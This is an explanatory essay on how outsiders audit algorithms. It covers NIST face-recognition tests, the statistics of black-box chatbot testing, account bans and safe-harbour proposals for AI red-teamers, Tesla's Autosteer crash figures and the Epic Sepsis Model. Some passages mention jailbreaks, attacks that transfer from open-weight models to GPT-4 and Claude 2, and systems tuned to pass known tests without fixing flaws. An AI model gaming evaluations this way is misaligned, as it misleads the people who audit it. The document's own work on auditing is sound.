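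The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition itself and published the results that December. It ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million government photographs of 8.5 million people. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The gap varied a lot between algorithms. Some from Asian developers showed no such disadvantage for Asian faces, and some of the most accurate algorithms were also among the fairest.

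These results answered Wood's first objection in general, because they showed that unequal error rates were common in face recognition too. They also made a recommended threshold less reassuring, since a single threshold can produce very different rates of false matches in different groups. But Amazon had not submitted Rekognition to NIST, so the study could not show how Rekognition performed. NIST had the photographs and the expertise, but it depended on developers to submit their algorithms.

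In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year. IBM and Microsoft announced restrictions the same week, and in 2021 Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely. The audits had given campaigners the evidence, but the companies acted only when the protests made selling to the police far more awkward.

### When a test finds nothing

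Gender classification suits this kind of testing unusually well because the program receives one photograph and gives one of two answers, and the tester already knows which is right. Outsiders can also test chatbots through their interfaces, as child-safety groups have done by posing as teenagers, but a test that finds no problems is much harder to interpret because a chatbot accepts any text and people may disagree about whether an answer was harmful.

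One failure is enough to disprove a claim that a model never does something. But Casper, Kolt and colleagues explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that interface tests cannot guarantee that no failures exist, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Even a thousand refusals to explain how to make a nerve agent are weak evidence that the model will always refuse.

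A short calculation shows how weak. Suppose that a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and that a tester makes n independent requests chosen at random. The probability that she sees no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, she can set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small values of p, the solution is about p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. After 100 requests with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. After 1,000, it could be as high as 0.3 per cent, and a product handling a million such requests a day might then fail 3,000 times daily. Microsoft's system made no errors on the collection's roughly 385 lighter-skinned men in 2017, so by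 the same rule its true error rate for that group could have been up to 0.8 per cent.

The bound holds only for the kind of request the tester sampled. If she asked in English, she has learned little about what happens in Zulu, and 1,000 rewordings of one question are not really 1,000 independent trials. Attackers are a bigger problem because they search for a request that works, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.5, instead of choosing requests at random. A million ordinary requests might never include the one they find. The bound also no longer applies once the developer changes the model, which it can do without telling anyone.

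An outsider who tests a chatbot through its public interface may not know which part of the system she has tested. A refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter. She can't examine the two separately, so she can't tell whether the model would be safe if someone got past the filter. Casper and colleagues also warn that developers who know about a test can change how their system behaves on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

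A tester with access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can calculate rather than guess which small changes to a request push it towards a forbidden answer. She can train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability the developer tried to suppress returns. She can also look for evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political opinions. Through the interface, a tester can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With access to the model's internal workings, she could check whether they contain any trace of the user's politics. If they don't, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to match the user's views.

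That last method is still more of a hope than a routine test. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that techniques for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect and nobody has worked out how to analyse a large model thoroughly. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, so they had a professional interest in deeper access, but their basic point about finite tests doesn't depend on who makes it.

Outsiders can partly get around their lack of inside access by developing an attack on a model whose weights are public and then trying it on the closed product. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way.

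*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats interface access as the minimum that an audit needs, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system that people use. Training data and design documents can't replace that evidence, since a system may behave differently from what its designers intended. The same method works on any model, whatever is inside. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but a company that makes it can't easily dismiss outsiders who test its products this way.

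### Losing the account

A company can end an outsider's research by closing the researcher's account. On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, computer scientists at New York University who studied political advertising. Volunteers for their project, the Ad Observatory, installed a browser extension that copied the adverts Facebook showed them and the reasons it gave for showing them. The researchers used the data to check Facebook's public archive of political adverts, which they had found to be incomplete.

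Facebook said that the extension broke its rules against automated data collection and threatened people's privacy. It also cited a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, that required it to protect users' data. Privacy was a fair concern in principle, since three years earlier Facebook had admitted that an academic's app had passed millions of users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect users' posts or information about their friends. Two days after the suspension, an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. The researchers' accounts remained suspended after the letter, and they also lost access to the other Facebook data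 that they had been using to study misinformation.

AI developers have even more control, because nobody can use most of their leading models without an account, and each person's conversations are private. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that the usual terms of service forbid much of what safety researchers do, including jailbreaks, and let the developer close an account without giving a reason. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce close copies of existing works, and the company suspended him repeatedly. He and others lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

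It is unclear how often this happened. Longpre and colleagues kept most of the cases anonymous and described enforcement at OpenAI as often lax. Their account of researchers' fears comes from informal conversations with colleagues who had decided to do such work anyway. It leaves out researchers who were deterred by the terms, so it may understate the problem.

### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, would commit a company not to sue people for good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. American developers could otherwise sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, or a copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts from suspension and give researchers a proper appeal if they were suspended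 anyway. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, and leave other people's data alone.

Developers worry that someone who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. The legal promise works fairly well here, because a court or the company can review what the person did and deny protection to anyone who broke the rules. The technical promise is harder to keep safely, since a company that sees a suspicious account has to decide at once whether to block it. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. As an alternative, they proposed an independent review after a suspension, which would be simpler for the company but could leave a researcher locked out in the meantime. Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal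 prosecution, for instance for generating illegal images.

Some developers had safe harbours in 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as breaking into accounts. Meta and Anthropic also kept "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, which made their promises much less useful to critics. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous.

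More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the safe harbour proposal in March 2024. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection. This was not an independent check, because everyone who wrote it had worked on the original proposal and it relied on the same review of seven companies. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended safe harbours to California's policymakers in June 2025, but had no power to require them. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. The restrictions still varied substantially in how strict and specific they were, so a researcher who wants to run the same test on all five products has to work out five sets of rules.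 The restrictions caused particular difficulties for security research and psychological studies.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to report security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, it covers AI safety as well as conventional security. It builds on HackerOne's earlier safe harbour for ordinary software and on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop prosecuting good-faith security researchers under the anti-hacking law. HackerOne has a commercial interest in more companies inviting outsiders to test their products. Still, a common standard would spare researchers from interpreting each developer's terms, though it protects them only when they test the products of a company that has adopted it.

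## The claim that Tesla's Autosteer cut crashes by 40 per cent

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. It combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front. The driver must supervise both at all times. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without identifying a defect. NHTSA (2017) wrote in its closing report that Teslas' crash rate had "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation."

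Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted that sentence the same day, as Fortune (2017) reported. The endorsement was valuable because it seemed to come from the government rather than from Tesla. But NHTSA had calculated the figure from data that Tesla supplied, and it didn't publish the number of crashes or miles. According to a footnote, the crash rates covered all driving before and after a car received Autosteer, whether or not the driver had switched it on.

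To check Tesla's claim, outsiders needed records from thousands of cars, which only Tesla and NHTSA had. Buying one Tesla was not enough, though Buolamwini and Gebru had been able to check face-analysis software just by opening an account. NHTSA counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, and these happened about once per million miles, so an owner who drove 12,000 miles a year would have one about every 80 years.

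### The request for the data

On 24 February 2017, Quality Control Systems Corporation, a small statistics firm in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the mileage and airbag data under the Freedom of Information Act. It had no decision by June, so it sued the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department. NHTSA then refused the request, saying that disclosure was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm", much the same reason drug companies give for withholding trial reports. After the court issued an opinion against NHTSA's position, the government released the data on 27 November 2018, 641 days after the request.

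Quality Control Systems Corp. published its analysis, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, in February 2019. The report says that the firm had no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors and that nobody else paid for the lawsuit or the report.

### Airbags divided by miles

NHTSA's method was simple. It added up the airbag deployments before Autosteer and divided them by the miles driven before Autosteer, then did the same for the period afterwards:

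before: 86 deployments ÷ 64.8 million miles = 1.33 per million miles

after: 192 deployments ÷ 235.9 million miles = 0.81 per million miles

The second rate is 39 per cent lower than the first. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the mileage at which each car received Autosteer, and Tesla had not supplied that for most cars. It had supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it. For some cars these were identical, which gave the exact mileage. For others they were thousands of miles apart, or one or both were missing.

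| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Deployments before | Miles before (millions) | Deployments after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical readings | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Two readings with a gap | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the reading after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

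The third row contains the plainest mistake. Those 14,260 cars had 15 airbag deployments before they received Autosteer, so they had been on the road, but NHTSA credited them with no miles for that period. The three early deployments in the fourth row have no miles either. Leaving out miles makes a crash rate too high, because it divides the same number of crashes by fewer miles. Here it mostly raised the rate before Autosteer, which made the later rate look like an improvement.

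These 18 deployments account for much of the 40 per cent drop. In the first two rows, where NHTSA counted miles both before and after Autosteer was installed, there were 68 deployments in 64.7 million miles before and 109 in 116.1 million miles after. The rate fell by about 11 per cent, from 1.05 to 0.94 per million miles.

Even that figure is unreliable because of the gaps in the second row. If a car's odometer read 5,000 miles shortly before installation and 15,000 at the next reading, NHTSA left the 10,000 miles in between out of both periods. Across the 8,881 cars, the gaps total about 58 million miles, more than twice the mileage that NHTSA counted before installation. The crash rate of these cars rose by about 60 per cent with Autosteer if all the missing miles came before installation, and fell by more than three-quarters if they all came after. Quality Control Systems Corp. found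 that the gaps were largest in cars with few recorded miles before Autosteer, which suggests that much of the missing driving happened before installation, though the amount is unknown.

### The cars with complete records

Only the 5,714 cars in the first row, 13 per cent of the total, had complete mileage for both periods. Their crash rate rose by 59 per cent, from 0.76 to 1.21 airbag deployments per million miles. The firm also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for the distance each car had driven. In that model, the odds of an airbag deployment were about 2.4 times as high after Autosteer, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 3.8.

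The analysis does not establish that Autosteer made these cars more dangerous. The firm itself doubted whether the data were good enough to measure the effect, partly because in its model, cars driven further were less likely to crash. That pattern may have arisen because cars that crashed were off the road for repairs.

The comparison is also biased against Autosteer, because the data include only cars that eventually received the software. Cars scrapped after a crash before then are missing, which makes the crash rate before Autosteer too low. Another bias favours Autosteer, because Tesla introduced automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before it. Some of the earlier miles were driven without these features, so the comparison may credit Autosteer with preventing crashes that they prevented. NHTSA could have reduced this problem by asking for data on the same models without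 Autopilot, but it didn't.

Insurance records suggested a smaller effect. In 2018 the Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by insurers, found that Teslas with Autopilot enabled had 13 per cent fewer collision claims, but no statistically significant change in injury claims or in claims for damage to other people's property.

NHTSA had called its own assessment "cursory" in May 2018, while fighting the lawsuit. When the firm published its analysis, the agency told Autocar that it was reviewing the report "with interest" and would comment as appropriate. Insurance Journal (2019) noted that Tesla had promoted the disputed figure. Tesla objected that the firm had relied on only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars, and that its fleet had driven far more miles since 2016. The firm did rely on only those cars, but the others lacked the mileage data that the calculation needs. Data from the later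 miles might show that Autopilot is safe, but it can't correct a figure calculated from earlier ones.

### Motorway miles

By then Tesla was publishing its own crash figures, starting with the third quarter of 2018. It reported the average miles between crashes for cars on Autopilot, for cars with only active safety features such as emergency braking, and for cars with neither. It counted a crash when an airbag or another active restraint deployed, and classed it as an Autopilot crash if the system had been on at any point in the five seconds before impact. It did not publish the number of crashes or the total mileage.

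Between July 2018 and March 2021, cars on Autopilot crashed 43 per cent less often per mile than cars with active safety features only. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic. Noah Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, tried to correct for this in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023). He took the mix of roads from an MIT study that recorded a small group of mostly Tesla drivers. They drove 93 per cent of their Autopilot miles and 30 per cent of their other miles on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as motorways. A national study that recorded about 3,500 drivers suggested that crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile on other roads as on motorways.

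These numbers are enough to show why the raw comparison misleads. Suppose that Autopilot has no effect on safety, and call the motorway crash rate 1:

Autopilot: (0.93 × 1) + (0.07 × 2.01) = 1.07

no Autopilot: (0.30 × 1) + (0.70 × 2.01) = 1.71

Autopilot would appear to cut crashes by 37 per cent just because of where people use it.

To remove this effect, Goodall estimated what each crash rate would have been if 28 per cent of the miles had been on motorways, as in the national study. In the first quarter of 2021, for example, Tesla reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot. With 93 per cent of those miles on motorways, that implies a rate of about 22.3 on motorways and 44.9 elsewhere. Combining these in the national proportions gives 38.6:

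(0.28 × 22.3) + (0.72 × 44.9) = 38.6

The rate without Autopilot barely changed, from 48.8 to 49.5, because drivers not using it were already on roughly the national mix of roads. Over all 11 quarters, Autopilot's advantage shrank from 43 per cent to 10 per cent, and in two of the quarters Autopilot did slightly worse.

Goodall also adjusted for drivers' age. Only 0.7 per cent of Tesla owners in one survey were under 25, compared with 12 per cent of American licence holders, and young drivers crash about twice as often as average. Adjusting Tesla's figures to match the national mix of ages raised its reported crash rates by about 11 per cent. The adjustment matters mainly for comparing Teslas with other cars, because owners are the same age whether or not they have switched on Autopilot.

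The 10 per cent is a rough estimate. Goodall had to choose which crashes in the national study best matched Tesla's definition, and he chose a broad category that included any crash serious enough to report to the police. In the same study, airbags deployed about as often on motorways as elsewhere, at 29 and 26 deployments per 100 million miles. Adjusting with those rates would have left Autopilot's advantage intact. They come from only about nine crashes, so they are a poor basis for a correction, but Tesla's definition does depend on airbags and other restraints. A 2020 analysis by Brad Templeton used fatal crashes instead and also found that the advantage narrowed substantially. Tesla could settle the matter by publishing separate rates for each type of road.

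In January 2023 Tesla replaced its crash rates for earlier quarters, leaving only two categories, with and without Autopilot. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compared the new rates with the old ones, recovered from the Internet Archive. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla had originally reported 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles without Autopilot but with active safety features, and 102.2 with neither. The new rate for all driving without Autopilot was 101.6. The revision made Autopilot seem nearly five times as safe as ordinary driving, instead of about twice as safe.

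The revised figure is odd because emergency braking turns on automatically at the start of every drive, and few drivers turn such features off. Some active safety feature should therefore have been running during most driving without Autopilot, and the combined rate should have been close to 48.8. Tesla said it had removed duplicates and crashes in which no restraint had deployed. Goodall considered whether Tesla had also classified the safety features in some unusual way or left out data, but he couldn't tell from the published averages.

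### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

Crash rates are little help in explaining why a particular car crashed. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla.

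They wanted the "collision snapshot", a file showing what the car's cameras and software had detected before the impact. The car had sent it to Tesla's servers moments after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla said for years that it did not have the file. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) describes how a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre that June. A technician copied what he could onto a memory stick and told the investigator that the data were corrupted.

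In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers got the computers back from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years extracting data from damaged Teslas. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. He refused, because starting it could have overwritten the file. He worked from a forensic copy instead and within minutes found the data and confirmation that Tesla's servers had received the snapshot. Tesla later acknowledged in court that it had had the data all along.

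The hacker used the file to make a video for the jury. It shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through them. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video helped the company because an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs replied that the car never warned McGee that the road was ending.

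The plaintiffs' lawyers also accused Tesla of hiding the file. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy on its central database. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but not improper. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the file, but ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it.

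In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts the compensation at $42.6 million and the punitive damages at a further $200 million. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and Tesla appealed. Business groups support Tesla, as do the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who want the court to reduce the punitive damages if it doesn't overturn the verdict, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending on 9 November, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's argument that the driver's recklessness had caused the crash.

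To get the file, the plaintiffs needed a lawsuit, physical possession of the computers and someone who understood them better than the police did. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the file from a similar crash today.

### Federal crash reports

Since June 2021 a federal order has required manufacturers to tell NHTSA about serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and about a wider range of crashes involving self-driving cars. The agency publishes much of this information. In the first batch, 273 driver-assistance crashes, or 69.6 per cent, involved Teslas, according to Streetsblog California (2022). That share is weak evidence that Tesla's system was more dangerous, because many Teslas had one and they report crashes to the company automatically, whereas some other manufacturers had to wait for a customer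 to complain. Quality Control Systems had found faulty mileage figures in the Autosteer data. The federal order does not require companies to report mileage at all, so, as Goodall points out, nobody can calculate crash rates from these reports.

Another difference is that the federal count covers crashes in which the system was on within 30 seconds of impact, while Tesla's quarterly reports used five seconds. If a driver takes over because the car is behaving dangerously and crashes ten seconds later, only the federal count includes the crash. A letter from Senator Markey's office raises the same objection to Tesla's safety figures and adds that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

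NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Manufacturers no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle was towed, so later totals are not comparable with earlier ones. Tesla also had the written descriptions of its crashes redacted as confidential business information in the entries NHTSA published that year. Readers could see when a crash happened and how badly people were hurt, but often couldn't tell what the car had done.

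NHTSA can demand more data than it publishes, but its own evidence is sometimes limited too. In a later Autopilot investigation, it analysed 956 crashes and set aside 489, some because another vehicle was at fault and others because there was not enough data to judge. In 2026 NHTSA requested records of crashes in poor visibility for another investigation, this time with a 15-second window.

### What Waymo publishes

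Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has released much more data than Tesla. It publishes its driverless mileage by city and a list of crashes that readers can match to the federal reports, and its descriptions of those crashes are public. An outsider can therefore calculate a crash rate and read what happened. Because the taxis have no drivers, there is also no dispute about whether the system was on.

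Choosing which human drivers to compare the taxis with is harder. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, calculated human crash rates for several cities, separating motorways from ordinary streets, which Tesla's reports do not do. They used public records of crashes and mileage, so other researchers can check their work. But police records miss many minor crashes. Goodall cites an estimate that drivers never report 24 per cent of crashes that only damage property. A company that reports every minor crash will look worse than it should unless analysts correct for these missing crashes, and the size of the correction is partly a matter of judgement.

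Outsiders were already using Waymo's crash reports when its cars still had test drivers. In 2017 Eric Teoh and David Kidd, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that the cars crashed less often than people in the national driving study. Goodall notes that this study included too many high-risk drivers, young and old, which made the cars look safer by comparison. In his own 2021 study, he found that other drivers rear-ended automated vehicles five times as often as they did ordinary cars, though much of the difference came from testing in cities.

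Swiss Re, an insurance company, later compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in Waymo cars with those for human drivers. It found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries in the Waymo cars. Waymo employees co-wrote the study, so it was not independent, but an insurer has good reasons to count claims accurately.

Deaths are too rare to compare so quickly. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016 that 100 cars would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years to show with 95 per cent confidence that their fatality rate was no worse than the national average. Waymo has many more cars and can cover the same distance sooner, but it keeps updating its software, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

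## Hospital researchers and the Epic Sepsis Model

Tesla kept most of the data that outsiders needed to check its crash figures. Hospitals that use prediction software can check it more easily, because they store both the predictions and what later happened to the patients. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan used their own hospital's records to test the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals were using.

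Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss cases. The model was supposed to warn them sooner.

### How the model raised alerts

Epic Systems sells the electronic records that more than half of American hospitals and health systems use. It built the first version of its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model is a formula that turns information in a patient's record, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines, into a score from 0 to 100. According to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score represents the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next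 six hours. The software updated the score every 15 minutes, and at Michigan a score of 6 or more triggered an alert.

Hospitals had practical reasons to use the model. It came with record software they already had, and federal agencies judge hospitals partly on sepsis. But hospitals had little evidence that the model worked, because Epic treated it as proprietary and nobody had published an adequate evaluation. Aquino describes an Epic report, available to customers, in which 16 per cent of alerts were correct at a threshold of 4 and 50 per cent at a threshold of 40. A hospital that chose a low threshold could expect most of its alerts to be false.

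### The Michigan study

Researchers judge a model like this partly by its sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis whom it flags, and its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis.

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A model with an AUC of 1 ranks every such pair correctly, and one with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than chance.

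*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63, while the company had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67 per cent, although it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. The table scales these results to 1,000 stays.

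| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The model flagged 181 patients and caught 22 of the 66 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33 per cent and its positive predictive value was 12 per cent. Staff picking 181 patients at random would have found about 12 of the cases, so the model did better than chance, but not by much. Doctors had promptly given antibiotics to all but about five of the 22 patients it caught, so staff would have had to check 181 patients to find the five or so whom an alert might have helped.

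### Epic's objections

Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes at length. It called the researchers' set-up hypothetical and said that they had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. (These are the five in every 1,000.)

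The complaint about the threshold was weak. Michigan used 6, which was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but it would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds missed at 6. Changing the threshold could not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The formula's weights were the same at every hospital, so customers had little else to tune.

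Epic had a stronger argument about the 183 patients, since a few hours can matter a great deal in sepsis. Staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find each one, which some hospitals might accept. But staff who see so many false alerts may stop paying attention to them.

The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic had counted hospital stays billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria based on those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Karandeep Singh, the senior researcher, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients. A 2023 study at another health system got an AUC of 0.83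 when it identified sepsis from diagnosis codes. Epic's figures were therefore probably honest results under its own definition.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. In a study of nine hospitals, it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Michigan's 0.63 and Epic's figures were therefore both poor guides to how the model would perform at another hospital.

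### Predictions made before treatment

Epic's way of dating sepsis could also make the model look accurate when it gave doctors no new information. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order goes into the record, and a model that uses medicines as an input can raise the patient's score in response.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how well the model predicted sepsis before clinicians suspected it. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9 per cent of which involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated the analysis with earlier cut-offs. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

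| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a patient with an alert was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient. In 85 per cent of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the criteria were met, so this stricter evaluation applied to most cases.

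The AUC below 0.5 probably makes the model look worse than it was. Patients with sepsis often had only a few hours of scores before someone ordered a test, while many patients without sepsis had days in which to reach a high score. The model also had less information early in a stay. But these difficulties don't fully explain the poor result, because Epic's revised model later did much better when researchers applied a similar cut-off.

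### The revised model

Epic released version 2 in 2022, replacing the single formula with a large set of decision trees. Epic trained it to predict sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of both infection and organ damage. Hospitals could now retrain it on their own patients' data. These changes addressed several criticisms in the 2021 study, but that doesn't show that the study caused them. Kamran and colleagues published too late to have influenced version 2.

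*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals around Boston. The model ran silently, so its scores could not influence the doctors. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) also tested it silently, on 31,951 hospital stays at three other hospitals in the area, using a version that nobody had retrained locally. The table gives their results for Sepsis-3, with one score per patient.

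| Study | Retrained locally | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

This time the hospitals' results supported Epic's performance claims, with AUCs similar to or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported to the Wong team in a video call. The later studies also support what Epic had said about thresholds. To catch 60 per cent of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so a single threshold would have worked badly for at least one of them. The benefit of retraining is less clear, since the model did nearly as well without it at the Tufts hospitals.

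Comparing these AUCs with the 0.63 from 2021 exaggerates the improvement. The first study included only admitted patients, while the later ones also included people who visited the emergency department and went home. Few of those people have sepsis and most get low scores, which raises the AUC. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The fairest comparison comes from the four health systems, where both versions scored the same patients. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new model's was higher at every site.

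Version 2 also seems much better at spotting sepsis before doctors do. When the Wong team counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also reported no significant loss of performance before treatment. That overstates their results a little, because their AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

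False alerts remain the main problem. Evaluations that use one score per patient miss many of them, because staff receive alerts throughout a stay. When Tuttle and colleagues checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The Wong team recommended silencing repeat alerts for a time, but in Tuttle and colleagues' analysis an eight-hour silence reduced the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later true ones. That result comes from one preprint and a version of the model without local retraining, but a hospital should check for the same effect before adopting such a rule.

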